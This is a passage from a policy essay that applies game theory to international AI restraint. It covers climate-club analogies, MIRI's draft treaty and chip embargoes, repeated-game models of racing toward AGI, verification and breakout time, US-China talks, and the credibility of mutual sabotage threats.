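Critics of arms control reply that no realistic danger or penalty could outweigh what the winner stands to gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, and that any agreement would be extremely unstable because breaking out would be so easy. In the RAND example, raising A from 100 to 1,000 raises the gain from racing alone from 16 to 196, before subtracting c, the harm that the country expects from the catastrophe. With c still at 10, the penalty for racing would have to exceed 186, more than 18 times c.

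Katzke and Futerman would answer that c can't stay at 10 if the prize is so large. But the danger must grow faster than the prize, because if A, B and c all increase tenfold, restraint fails by 60 instead of 6. Faster growth is plausible if the prize has a limit and the danger includes human extinction, but a government may not see it that way. If it puts the chance of losing control at 1%, it will race for a prize worth a fiftieth of the harm from extinction, even if it trusts its rival to hold back.

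Ash adds that nuclear deterrence is a poor model because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that discovers a rival's secret project only when it succeeds has no way to retaliate. The stag hunt essay answers Ash's argument about payoffs, since a government that fears doom enough won't start a secret project. But to deter a government that fears doom less, its rivals would have to find the project and impose the penalty before the AI was finished.

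## Checking governments that could stay outside

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a third government can stay outside the regime even if the United States and China restrain each other. It can then free-ride on the safety that members create by accepting inspections and giving up products. It may also attract the projects that members forbid. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* warns of AI "safe havens", whose governments might welcome risky projects as an economic opportunity or a strategic advantage. For the regime to be a stable equilibrium, joining it has to be a best response too.

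### When a coalition is stable

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, assuming the other governments' membership stays fixed. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium in the decision whether to join.

As an illustration, suppose ten identical countries share an atmosphere. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to all ten, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because a second would cost it more than the 1 it would gain. In a coalition of m countries, each member counts the benefit to all m, so it cuts m units. If one member leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit and the others cut m − 1 each.

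| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With no coalition, each country gets 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each gets 50, but a country that leaves gets 81.5, because the other nine still cut 81 units of pollution between them. Only coalitions of two or three countries are stable. Keeping all ten in would require a penalty for leaving of more than 31.5. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus found the same coalition sizes for identical countries, regardless of how many countries there are or how much damage pollution does.

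*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) reached a similar conclusion earlier about treaties that no third party can enforce. In one of its models, the number of signatories, the treaty's terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In the other, countries face the same choice repeatedly and can threaten only punishments that they would not later agree to call off. Both models imply that a treaty achieves little more than no treaty when many countries share the resource. According to Nordhaus, Barrett later reviewed actual treaties and found that very few made countries do much more for a global public good than they would have anyway, and that those few included penalties from outside the agreement, such as trade restrictions.

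### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus's climate club is the closest worked-out precedent for a regime that puts a price on staying outside. Members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike sanctions that hurt the countries imposing them, a modest tariff is a credible threat because it benefits the countries that impose it. In Nordhaus's model, an extra 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1% and lowers China's by 0.018%.

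In one example, the other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 per ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff on outsiders, it is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion from trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining and taxing the remaining outsiders. After subtracting the $8.2 billion, joining is better by $44.1 billion a year. Much of that gain would disappear if everyone joined, because no outsiders would be left to tax, but a country that left a complete club would still face everyone else's tariffs.

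Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton, with tariffs from 0% to 10%. His test was stricter than the one above, because a stable club also had to survive groups of regions joining or leaving together. The table gives some of the results.

| Carbon price per ton | Members with no tariff | Members with a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0 | 9 at 1%, all 15 at 3% |
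| $50 | 0 | About 3 at 2%, 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 0 | About 4 at 9% |

The approximate figures are averages for clubs whose membership kept changing. Nordhaus also started the model from the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no penalty for staying out. Those simulations all ended with no cooperation.

The $100 row matters most for AI. A higher carbon price makes membership much more expensive, while the tariff costs an outsider no more than before, so most regions prefer to pay the tariff and few members are left to charge it. A ban on frontier training is also demanding, at least for a government that could host a leading developer, so a small trade penalty would probably not be enough to make that government join.

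### When outsiders hit back

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. Later work drops that assumption. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, Hagen and Schneider argue that trade measures can keep members from leaving a global club but can undermine cooperation in a small one if outsiders retaliate. In their earlier study, which the university also describes, sanctions helped only if the club was already large when it introduced them and included both Europe and the United States. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

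Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, are more optimistic. In their model, outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs, but every country still joins if the founders don't set the carbon price too high. If the European Union and the United States found the club, the highest price everyone will accept is $53 per ton. With China as a third founder, that price rises to $89, and the club achieves 68% of the ideal cut in emissions. The EU alone could achieve 33%.

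Other designs don't offer all countries the same terms. Bourany (2024) finds that the best club has a 50% tariff and still leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, because a carbon price low enough to attract them would weaken the club too much. In *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024), a second tier of countries can avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price.

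All these results come from simulations. The size of the penalty needed varies among them, but in all of them the founders need a large share of world trade. For AI, the corresponding source of power is control over chips and over access to the largest markets.

### Three ways to reach across borders

The most ambitious of the three ways Extinction Bounties proposes to make its fines global is a treaty in which countries jointly define the forbidden work. If that takes too long, a coalition could pass matching laws and put economic and diplomatic pressure on other countries. The site suggests the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia as members. This group would be a promising start as a climate club, but it leaves out China, the country most able to continue the race without the others.

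The last route needs only one powerful country. The United States already applies some of its laws abroad, such as those on foreign bribery and dollar transactions. Extinction Bounties suggests that the US could also fine anyone who does business with Americans for doing forbidden AI work anywhere in the world. International insurers would then spread the same standards to other countries.

This threat would work best against a company with American customers, investors or bank accounts. A state laboratory with none of these has much less to lose. Extinction Bounties argues that armed conflict is very unlikely because the rule would affect only a few thousand top researchers. But a government would care a great deal about even a few thousand researchers if it believed they could win it a decisive advantage. The United States would also have to fine its own developers, or other governments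 would see the law as a way to protect American companies.

### One defector is enough

A climate club can work without every country because each member's emission cuts reduce the total harm. In Nordhaus's model, a club with a $50 carbon price and a 6% tariff achieves more than 90% of the possible gain even though two regions stay out. An AI agreement, however, may achieve almost nothing if one capable country stays out.

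The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, starts from this premise. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods. In a paper setting out MIRI's proposed treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries that they did not enforce elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years, so on these estimates a partial coalition would only delay the danger.

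Small risks also add up across countries. As an illustration, if 20 governments stay outside and each has an independent 2% chance of hosting a successful forbidden project, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them will host one.

However, a government that hosts the world's only dangerous AI project destroys the safety it was getting for free and bears its own share of the catastrophe, whereas a small country that leaves a climate agreement keeps nearly all the benefit of other countries' cuts. A government that fears catastrophe enough will host nothing and free-ride only by letting others pay for inspections. The coalition's problem is the government that fears catastrophe least. As MIRI points out, a partial agreement slows the most cautious countries while the reckless ones race ahead.

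Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold, but noted that it would raise different problems. Many combinations of countries could keep emissions below it, so the club's membership might never settle. If a single forbidden AI project is enough to cause disaster, every country able to host one has to refrain from doing so, so it is vital to keep the number of such countries small.

### How the MIRI draft treats non-members

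MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tries to restrain non-member governments by controlling chips. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a limit some existing models exceed. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions. Only member states could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The treaty's technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to anyone else.

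The table uses illustrative figures to show how this changes an outside government's choice. Hosting a forbidden project would bring the government 12 in investment and influence, minus 3 for its own share of the danger. Joining the coalition would give it chips worth 4, minus 1 for the burden of inspections. In the first row, outsiders can buy chips too, so joining brings only the burden. In the second row, the coalition denies them chips, which cuts the value of hosting from 12 to 5.

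| Chip policy | Join | Stay out, host nothing | Stay out, host a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can buy chips | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Only members can buy chips | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, the government gets 4 from chips whether or not it joins, so even a government that doesn't want to host a project would stay out to avoid the inspections. Staying out and hosting a project is better still, and only a penalty above 10 would make joining the best choice. In the second row, joining is best without a further penalty. Denying chips reduces the gain from the forbidden activity, whereas a tariff charges outsiders for polluting without reducing what they gain from it.

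Nordhaus's tariff benefits the countries that charge it, but the chip embargo costs the sellers money, so each has a reason to make exceptions. There are few sellers to watch, though. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Because Taiwan's status complicates its membership, the draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

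Under the draft, non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, though inspectors would monitor its use. The commentary says members could ban such rentals too. MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, whose companies might otherwise undercut those that follow the rules. To attract smaller countries, MIRI proposes giving them access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs. Under the draft, the members of the Executive Council would pay for the regular budget, which removes one reason for a small country to stay out. But the draft only encourages members to help detect forbidden work in non-member countries, so members could free-ride on one another's intelligence services.

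A government might also join for the chips and then leave, so the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously before one member sold chip-making equipment to another. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. But a government that planned to race would have a strong reason to keep them. The commentary notes this risk, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and suggests stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

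*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a much easier exit, allowing members to leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, largely because a non-member might realistically develop frontier AI. This would make joining less risky for a government that feared being overtaken by an outsider, but one outsider's project could also break up the whole agreement within months.

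If trade restrictions and other pressure failed, the MIRI draft would allow members to sabotage or attack a project in any country, including one that never signed. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how often members might face that decision. The treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Under an agreement on superintelligence, each of those four cases would count as a failure.

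MIRI expects control of chips to limit what countries outside the agreement can do, because their existing chips would wear out and they could not make equally good replacements. Better algorithms would weaken this control, because a dangerous project would need fewer chips. The draft agreement bans research into such algorithms in member countries and forbids their citizens to assist it abroad, but researchers elsewhere could continue. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through better algorithms.

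## Checking restraint over time, as AGI comes closer

The test for two rival governments let each choose only once between restraining and racing. Real governments can choose again every year, after seeing some of what their rivals did the year before. A country that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation later, and that prospect can deter cheating even without a fine. But this deterrent works only while there is future cooperation to lose, and there may be none after AGI.

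### How repetition sustains restraint

Suppose two countries play the same game round after round. With illustrative payoffs, each gets 3 in a round if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

If the game is repeated, a country can hold back until its rival races, and then race in every later round. Game theorists call this the grim trigger strategy, because one violation ends cooperation for good. When both countries follow it, a cheater gains 1 in the current round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cheating leaves a country worse off on average once the chance of another round is above one in three. The threat is credible because a country whose rival is racing is better off racing too. However, a false alarm would end the pact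 just as real cheating would.

The folk theorem generalizes this result. If players value the future enough and never know which round will be the last, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than it could secure for itself against hostile rivals. Mutual restraint is one such outcome, but so is a pattern in which one country races every tenth round and the other tolerates it, so the theorem shows that restraint is possible without predicting that it will occur.

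In the example, the countries can't sustain restraint if they know which round is last. Neither has any future cooperation to lose in that round, so both race. Both then know that restraint in the second-to-last round will earn them nothing later, so they race in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they race from the first.

### When AGI can end the game

Abraham and colleagues adapt the repeated game to a technology that arrives only once. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect interim payoffs from incremental progress and play again. If AGI does arrive, they collect the payoffs of the single-round game and stop.

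In the single-round example (A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10), a country got 60 if both restrained, 50 if both raced and 66 if it raced alone. We can add the interim payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0 from the game above.

On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass before AGI arrives. If both countries restrain throughout, each expects

60 + 3p/(1 − p).

A country that races while its rival restrains gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round. If it does not, the country gets 4, and both countries race from then on. The cheater expects

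66(1 − p) + p × [4 + 50 + p/(1 − p)].

Restraint is an equilibrium when the first expression is larger. Multiplying both by (1 − p) and collecting terms gives

13p² − 21p + 6 < 0,

which holds when p is above about 0.37. Restraint therefore survives as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below about 63%.

| Chance of AGI in each round | Value of restraining | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
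| 10% | 87.0 | 63.3 |
| 30% | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| 50% | 63.0 | 60.5 |
| 70% | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 60.3 | 64.8 |

In the single-round game, the same two countries both raced, and restraint needed a price above 6. Here it needs no price until AGI is close. Much of the deterrent to cheating is the expected loss from catastrophe in the race it would provoke. If all the interim payoffs were zero, the threshold for p would barely change, from 0.371 to 0.375.

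Repetition can sustain restraint only if each country responds to what its rival does. Abraham and colleagues include a "historyless" version in which each country commits to one strategy until AGI arrives. With these figures, restraint is never an equilibrium in that version, because a country that races alone does better than if it had also shown restraint, both before AGI (4 against 3) and when it arrives (66 against 60).

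A larger prize makes restraint harder to sustain. If A were 1,000 instead of 100, restraint would require p above 0.88, so it would fail once the chance of AGI in a round passed about 12%.

The result also depends on mutual restraint having a higher payoff than mutual racing until AGI arrives. That is plausible if racing wastes money or causes accidents, but a government might expect faster development to bring better products and faster growth. If we swap the two payoffs, so that mutual racing brings 3 a round and mutual restraint brings 1, restraint holds only if the chance of AGI in a round is between about 33% and 40%. When AGI is further off, the countries prefer the returns from racing, and when it is closer, they prefer to gamble on the prize.

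In the model, AGI has the same chance of arriving whether or not anyone races, so restraint affects only who builds it and how dangerously. If racing also made AGI arrive sooner, a cheater would be more likely to finish before its rival could respond. For example, if p is 0.5 while both restrain but falls to 0.1 once anyone races, cheating is worth 64.8 and restraint 63, so a pact that would hold if p stayed at 0.5 breaks down.

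### Why domestic oversight comes first

Grim trigger works only if a country knows when its rival has cheated. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Sytsma and Moon, drops the assumption that countries can observe cheating directly. Its model has two stages. In the first, each country chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, the countries interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in every period each can comply, race openly or cheat covertly.

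A state that races openly gives its rival an immediate reason to stop restraining itself. A covert cheater hopes to keep its rival's restraint for as long as the secret lasts, so the covert option makes verification necessary. We can calculate how much verification is needed by adding imperfect detection to the earlier example and letting the pact continue after any round in which the rival notices nothing. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, a 6% chance of catching a cheat in the act is enough to deter cheating, but with a 50% chance of AGI, the chance of catching a cheat must exceed 58%.

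Domestic oversight comes first because a government cannot show a rival what it does not know itself. Suppose a company is secretly training a forbidden model. If its government has no record of who owns large numbers of chips, it may sincerely report that everyone is complying. A rival cannot tell this report from a lie, so it has no reason to rely on it. Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend treating registers of computing power, licences, facility audits and incident reports as part of national security, since these produce the evidence that a pact would depend on.

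Oversight is costly, so a country may not want to build it first if it doubts that its rival will follow. Suppose a working pact is worth 10 to each of two countries, and the oversight it needs costs one of them 2 and the other 7. If both build it, they gain 8 and 3. If only one does, it bears the cost and gets no pact. It is an equilibrium for both to build oversight, but also for neither to, so two countries that would prefer a verified pact can remain stuck without one.

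The country with the higher oversight cost determines whether a pact is possible. If its oversight cost 12 instead of 7, it would refuse even if it trusted its rival completely. But if the rival paid 3 of the 12, both would still gain, the rival by 5 and the country it helped by 1. In the example, helping to pay for a rival's regulators is the cheapest way to get a pact. Sytsma and Moon suggest this kind of help, through technical assistance or shared monitoring systems.

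### Why verification loses force near AGI

Detection deters cheating only if there is still time to punish it. As rivals come to believe that AGI is near, that time runs out, and even the best inspectors can do little more than report who is about to win. In the earlier example, once the chance of AGI in a round is above 63%, even certain detection alone does not deter cheating.

Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed and list this as a limitation. If p falls over time and both countries can see it falling, restraint may fail much earlier than the 63% figure implies. Suppose both know that from 2032 onwards, AGI will be too close for restraint to hold. They will both race in 2032 whatever happens in 2031, so a country that cheats in 2031 loses no later cooperation. Both therefore race in 2031, and by the same reasoning in 2030. Restraint is easier to sustain if the date is uncertain, because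 a country that cheats may then give up years of cooperation.

A rising catastrophe cost, like the cumulative risk in Root's model, could instead help sustain restraint. If c grew from 10 to more than 16 as AGI approached, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium in the example however near AGI was. But this requires both governments to become more afraid of catastrophe as the prize gets closer.

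### Penalties that outlast AGI

Sytsma and Moon's remedy is to tie what a state gets after AGI to how it behaved before. The next table adds a penalty to the earlier example to show why the timing matters. It gives the smallest penalty that would make restraint an equilibrium if the rival always detects cheating.

| Chance of AGI in each round | Penalty possible only before AGI | Penalty possible before or after AGI |
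|---|---|---|
| 50% | None needed | None needed |
| 70% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 45 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 585 | 5.8 |

If reaching AGI ends the penalty, the penalty needed to deter racing grows without limit as AGI approaches. A trade sanction that takes a year to hurt barely deters a country that expects to have AGI in six months. If the penalty still applies after AGI, it never has to exceed 6, the gain from racing alone in the single-round game.

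The penalty would be hard to impose on an offender that may have AGI. Another RAND report describes how an early lead could turn into a "decisive economic advantage". A country with better AI puts it to use, reinvests the proceeds and widens its lead until its rivals can no longer catch up through policy or market competition alone. Those rivals could hardly make the leader pay a penalty. They might hold its money in advance, as in Tan's escrow proposal, but a country that expected to gain much more from AGI would forfeit the deposit.

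Punishing a cheater that loses the race is easier, because the winner can refuse to share its AGI. In the example, a country that races alone still comes second 30% of the time, and coming second is normally worth 20. If AGI were certain to arrive in the current round, losing all access to the winner's AGI would reduce the cheater's expected payoff by 0.3 × 20 = 6, which exactly cancels its gain from racing. With any larger prize, cheating would be the better choice. The winner might also prefer to sell its AGI to a former cheater, in which case the threat to withhold it isn't credible.

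Outside governments could help enforce penalties after AGI if it still depended on things they controlled, such as chip factories or large markets. That would give them power over a winner with a modest lead, but probably not over one that could soon replace whatever they withheld. Post-AGI penalties therefore look weakest when the winner's advantage is large, which is also when cheating is most tempting.

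Sytsma and Moon would set up these instruments early, while states can still enforce them with ordinary punishments. A state that refuses to place a deposit ten years before AGI can face trade restrictions for all ten years. If it refuses in the final year, or demands its deposit back then, other states may have nothing left to threaten it with.

### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is how long a cheater needs to get decisively ahead. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Detection time is how long its rivals need to discover the cheating. Punishment can deter only if detection and response together take less time than breakout.

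Suppose a country racing openly could break out in eight months, and that secrecy would slow it to 14. If its rival discovered the secret project after ten months and needed another three to respond, the response would come a month before breakout. If a better training method then cut the secret project from 14 months to 12, the response would come a month too late, even though the inspectors had found the project just as quickly.

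This comparison also lets us interpret a round in the repeated model as the time a rival takes to discover cheating and respond. Restraint then holds while the chance of AGI arriving within that time is below 63%. If the chance of AGI is 5% each month, the rival has about 19 months to discover cheating and respond. At 20% a month it has a little over four months, and at 50% about six weeks. A verification system that is fast enough today could therefore become too slow as the monthly chance of AGI rises, even if its performance stays the same.

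Parties to a pact can lengthen breakout time by drawing the line further from AGI, because a cheater then has further to go. The low limit on training runs in the MIRI draft treaty has this effect. But such a limit also requires everyone to give up more AI that would be useful, which makes joining less attractive.

Breakout times also differ between countries. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Trump says the United States leads China by "at least a year". If that is right, the United States would need less time to break out, so China would have to detect cheating sooner than the United States would. Equal inspection rights would then leave China less protected.

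### What hardware guarantees could add

Some proposals would build the limit into the chips. A chip might be unusable in training runs above the agreed size, or stop working unless inspectors regularly renewed its licence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers such hardware-enabled mechanisms alongside electrical infrastructure, secure enclosures for AI hardware and ways for two sides to verify each other's hardware and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI, so a cheater who gets past one may still be caught by another.

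The argument for hardware guarantees is that they shrink the first defector's advantage. Without them, a government that decides to cheat can redirect its data centres the same day. The guarantees mean it first has to defeat the protection on thousands of chips or make unprotected ones, which gives its rival time to notice and catch up.

In the RAND model, a hardware guarantee raises x, the chance that a restrained country still reaches AGI first when its rival races. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.35 cuts the gain from racing alone when AGI arrives from 6 to 2. Restraint then survives until the chance of AGI in a round reaches about 82%, instead of 63%. At an x of 0.375, that gain disappears and restraint holds however close AGI is. Punishment deters less as AGI approaches because it comes later, while a hardware guarantee reduces the cheater's immediate gain.

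It is unclear how much x would rise in practice. A state has the chips in its own buildings and can spend years learning to break their protection. It may also have older, unprotected chips, and better algorithms would let it do more with those. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a back door in the protection, so both would need to inspect the design.

A guarantee built only into American chips would not bind China for long. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has seen few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under licence, as Chinese firms try to build their own. He thinks those firms are probably many years behind. If so, there may still be time to agree on a common standard before most of China's computing power comes from Chinese chips,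 but Chinese chipmakers would have to adopt it too.

Sytsma and Moon recommend trusted hardware for a different reason. It can prove compliance without exposing sensitive information. A chip could confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing the AI model. That would lower the cost of transparency in the first stage of their model. It might also ease a concern Trump raised in September, when he told reporters he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead.

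### Where the United States and China stand

In September, the two countries agreed on a dialogue that has no verification or enforcement and sets no limit on AGI development. Trump said at the time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The agreement also included a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Even a well-run channel would carry only what each side chose to report, and a country that was secretly cheating would not report it.

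The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described more ambitious plans on November 10. He expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. For Sytsma and Moon, this is the most useful part of the dialogue, because governments that learn to test their own companies' models are building the oversight a pact would need. Exchanging best practices still falls far short of letting a rival check the results.

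Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers how armies use AI rather than how fast companies develop it, so either country could comply while racing to AGI. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the two countries' AI dialogue in September, and that the next round was set for November 27.

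The leaders' personal relationship is a weak substitute for verification. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Trump tells Xi there will never be a problem as long as the two of them are in charge. Trump has about two years left in office. If his successor might abandon the understanding, both countries have less future cooperation to lose by cheating now, and a leader who cares only about his own term faces something close to a known final round of the game.

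Meanwhile, the United States is trying to slow China without its consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The restrictions may lengthen China's breakout time, but they leave America's unchanged and give China no assurance that the United States will restrain itself.

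## Checking the threat of sabotage

American chip restrictions slow China's AI projects without China's consent, and sabotage could slow them far more. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a country that bids for dominance loses its project to sabotage by a rival acting in self-defence.

### Why proponents think MAIM is already here

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives an "intelligence recursion" as an example of what would trigger an attack. This is when AI systems carry out all the research needed to build better AI systems, rather than only assisting human researchers. The response would escalate in steps, from covert disruption of the project to open attack and, at the extreme, wider hostilities.

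Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to behave this way whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. A rival that builds a superintelligence could lose control of it, endangering every country, or keep control and dominate the others. Either outcome threatens a state's survival, so the state has reason to act before the project is finished. Declaring a policy is meant to make such action less dangerous by adding agreed limits, graduated responses and inspections.

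In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney restate the argument as a series of steps. Superintelligence would bring world domination. China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China, so both hold back. The claims about the two countries describe best responses, and either could be false while the other is true.

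### Would the threatener attack?

A threat can support a Nash equilibrium even if nobody would carry it out. Suppose a government threatens to attack any forbidden project but would back down if a rival started one. If the rival believes the threat and holds back, neither side gains by changing strategy, because the rival expects to lose by racing and the government never has to carry out the attack.

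Subgame perfection is a stricter test that rules out such bluffs. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after the players have made some moves. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each player's plan is a best response in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 1975 paper by the economist Reinhard Selten for the underlying idea of a credible commitment. Basu's regulator failed this test because it preferred not to fine a developer that had already raced.

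To apply the test to MAIM, we start with a threatener whose rival is already racing. Suppose the rival's success would cost the threatener 40, and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing it (all the payoffs and probabilities in this section's examples are illustrative). The attack is then worth 20. If it costs 15, the threatener gains 5 by attacking, so the threat is credible. If it costs 25, the threatener would lose 5, so the racer can ignore the threat. In general, the threat is credible when

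rL > K,

where r is the chance that sabotage works, L is the loss it would avert and K is its cost.

Much of K may come from the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If the attack itself has a cost of 5 and a war has a cost of 400, a 2.5% chance of war makes the total expected cost 15, and a 5% chance makes it 25. So the threat's credibility can depend on a difference in the chance of war that no government could measure.

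Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could deliberately raise K by committing to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. That commitment would have to pass the same test, and it is doubtful that a president would start a nuclear war over a data centre.

L depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will be confident enough in its power to risk war. The leader's advantage may stay small, rivals may steal its models, and nuclear forces may remain able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology when much less is at stake. This is good evidence that states will plan sabotage, but weaker evidence that their leaders would risk war to carry it out.

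In an exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted the US government to respond more aggressively. Patell and Guest note that researchers' estimates of the likelihood of preventive war over AI vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

### Would the racer stop?

A credible threat of sabotage may still fail to deter a country from racing, because the sabotage may not work. Suppose the project costs the country 5, success is worth 25 and its rival is certain to attack. If sabotage works half the time, racing brings an average of 0.5 × 25 − 5 = 7.5 and restraint brings 0, so the country races. The threat deters it only if sabotage works more than 80% of the time, because the expected value of success is then less than the project's cost of 5.

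Becker's rule gives the same threshold. The penalty M is the loss of the prize, worth 25, and the gain from racing unopposed is 20, so the chance of losing the prize must exceed 20/25. A legislature can sometimes make up for poor detection by raising the fine, but sabotage that only stops the project can't take away more than the prize.

The table combines the threatener's choice with the racer's for an attack that costs 25.

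| Chance that sabotage works | Threatener's gain from attacking | Racer's payoff from racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 20 (the threatener does not attack) | Racing without sabotage |
| 70% | 3 | 2.5 | Racing with sabotage |
| 90% | 11 | −2.5 | Restraint |

If sabotage has a 70% chance of success, the threat is credible but the country races anyway. With the figures in the table, this happens when the chance is between 62.5% and 80%. Higher stakes make this result more likely. Doubling both the racer's prize and the threatener's loss widens the range to between about 31% and 90%, because the threatener becomes more willing to attack and the racer becomes more willing to take the risk.

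MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raises this problem without doing the arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a contest for permanent dominance, and MIRI doubts that the threat of delay would deter a state that believed so much was at stake. MIRI also notes that governments may be risk-averse, so a lower chance of success might deter them. But fear of being left behind can make deterrence harder. If a country expects to lose 10 that way, as it might in Tan's suicide region, winning is worth 35 more than losing, and sabotage has to work about 86% of the time to deter it.

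Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state would lose its programme whether it halted the programme voluntarily or a rival sabotaged it. In the example, if sabotage always works, a country that races gets a payoff only 5 lower than one that holds back. If the project earned 6 from ordinary products before the attack, the country would still do better by racing.

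Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. Graduated responses might steer it towards less dangerous methods, and if it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions. These are real benefits, but they come from a slower and more hostile race rather than an equilibrium of restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race whatever the consequences if it expected these responses.

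### Stopping a project or punishing its owner

Deterrence by denial is a threat to make a forbidden action fail. Deterrence by punishment is a threat of harm elsewhere, such as economic sanctions after an invasion, that would leave even a successful offender worse off.

Punishment can compensate for unreliable sabotage. If the threatener also does 10 of damage to the racer's wider economy, the racer's expected payoff at a 50% success rate falls from 7.5 to −2.5. But punishment is harder to make credible than denial, because the extra damage doesn't prevent the threatener's own loss of 40. Once the project has failed or succeeded, the threatener may gain nothing from inflicting further harm and still face retaliation for it.

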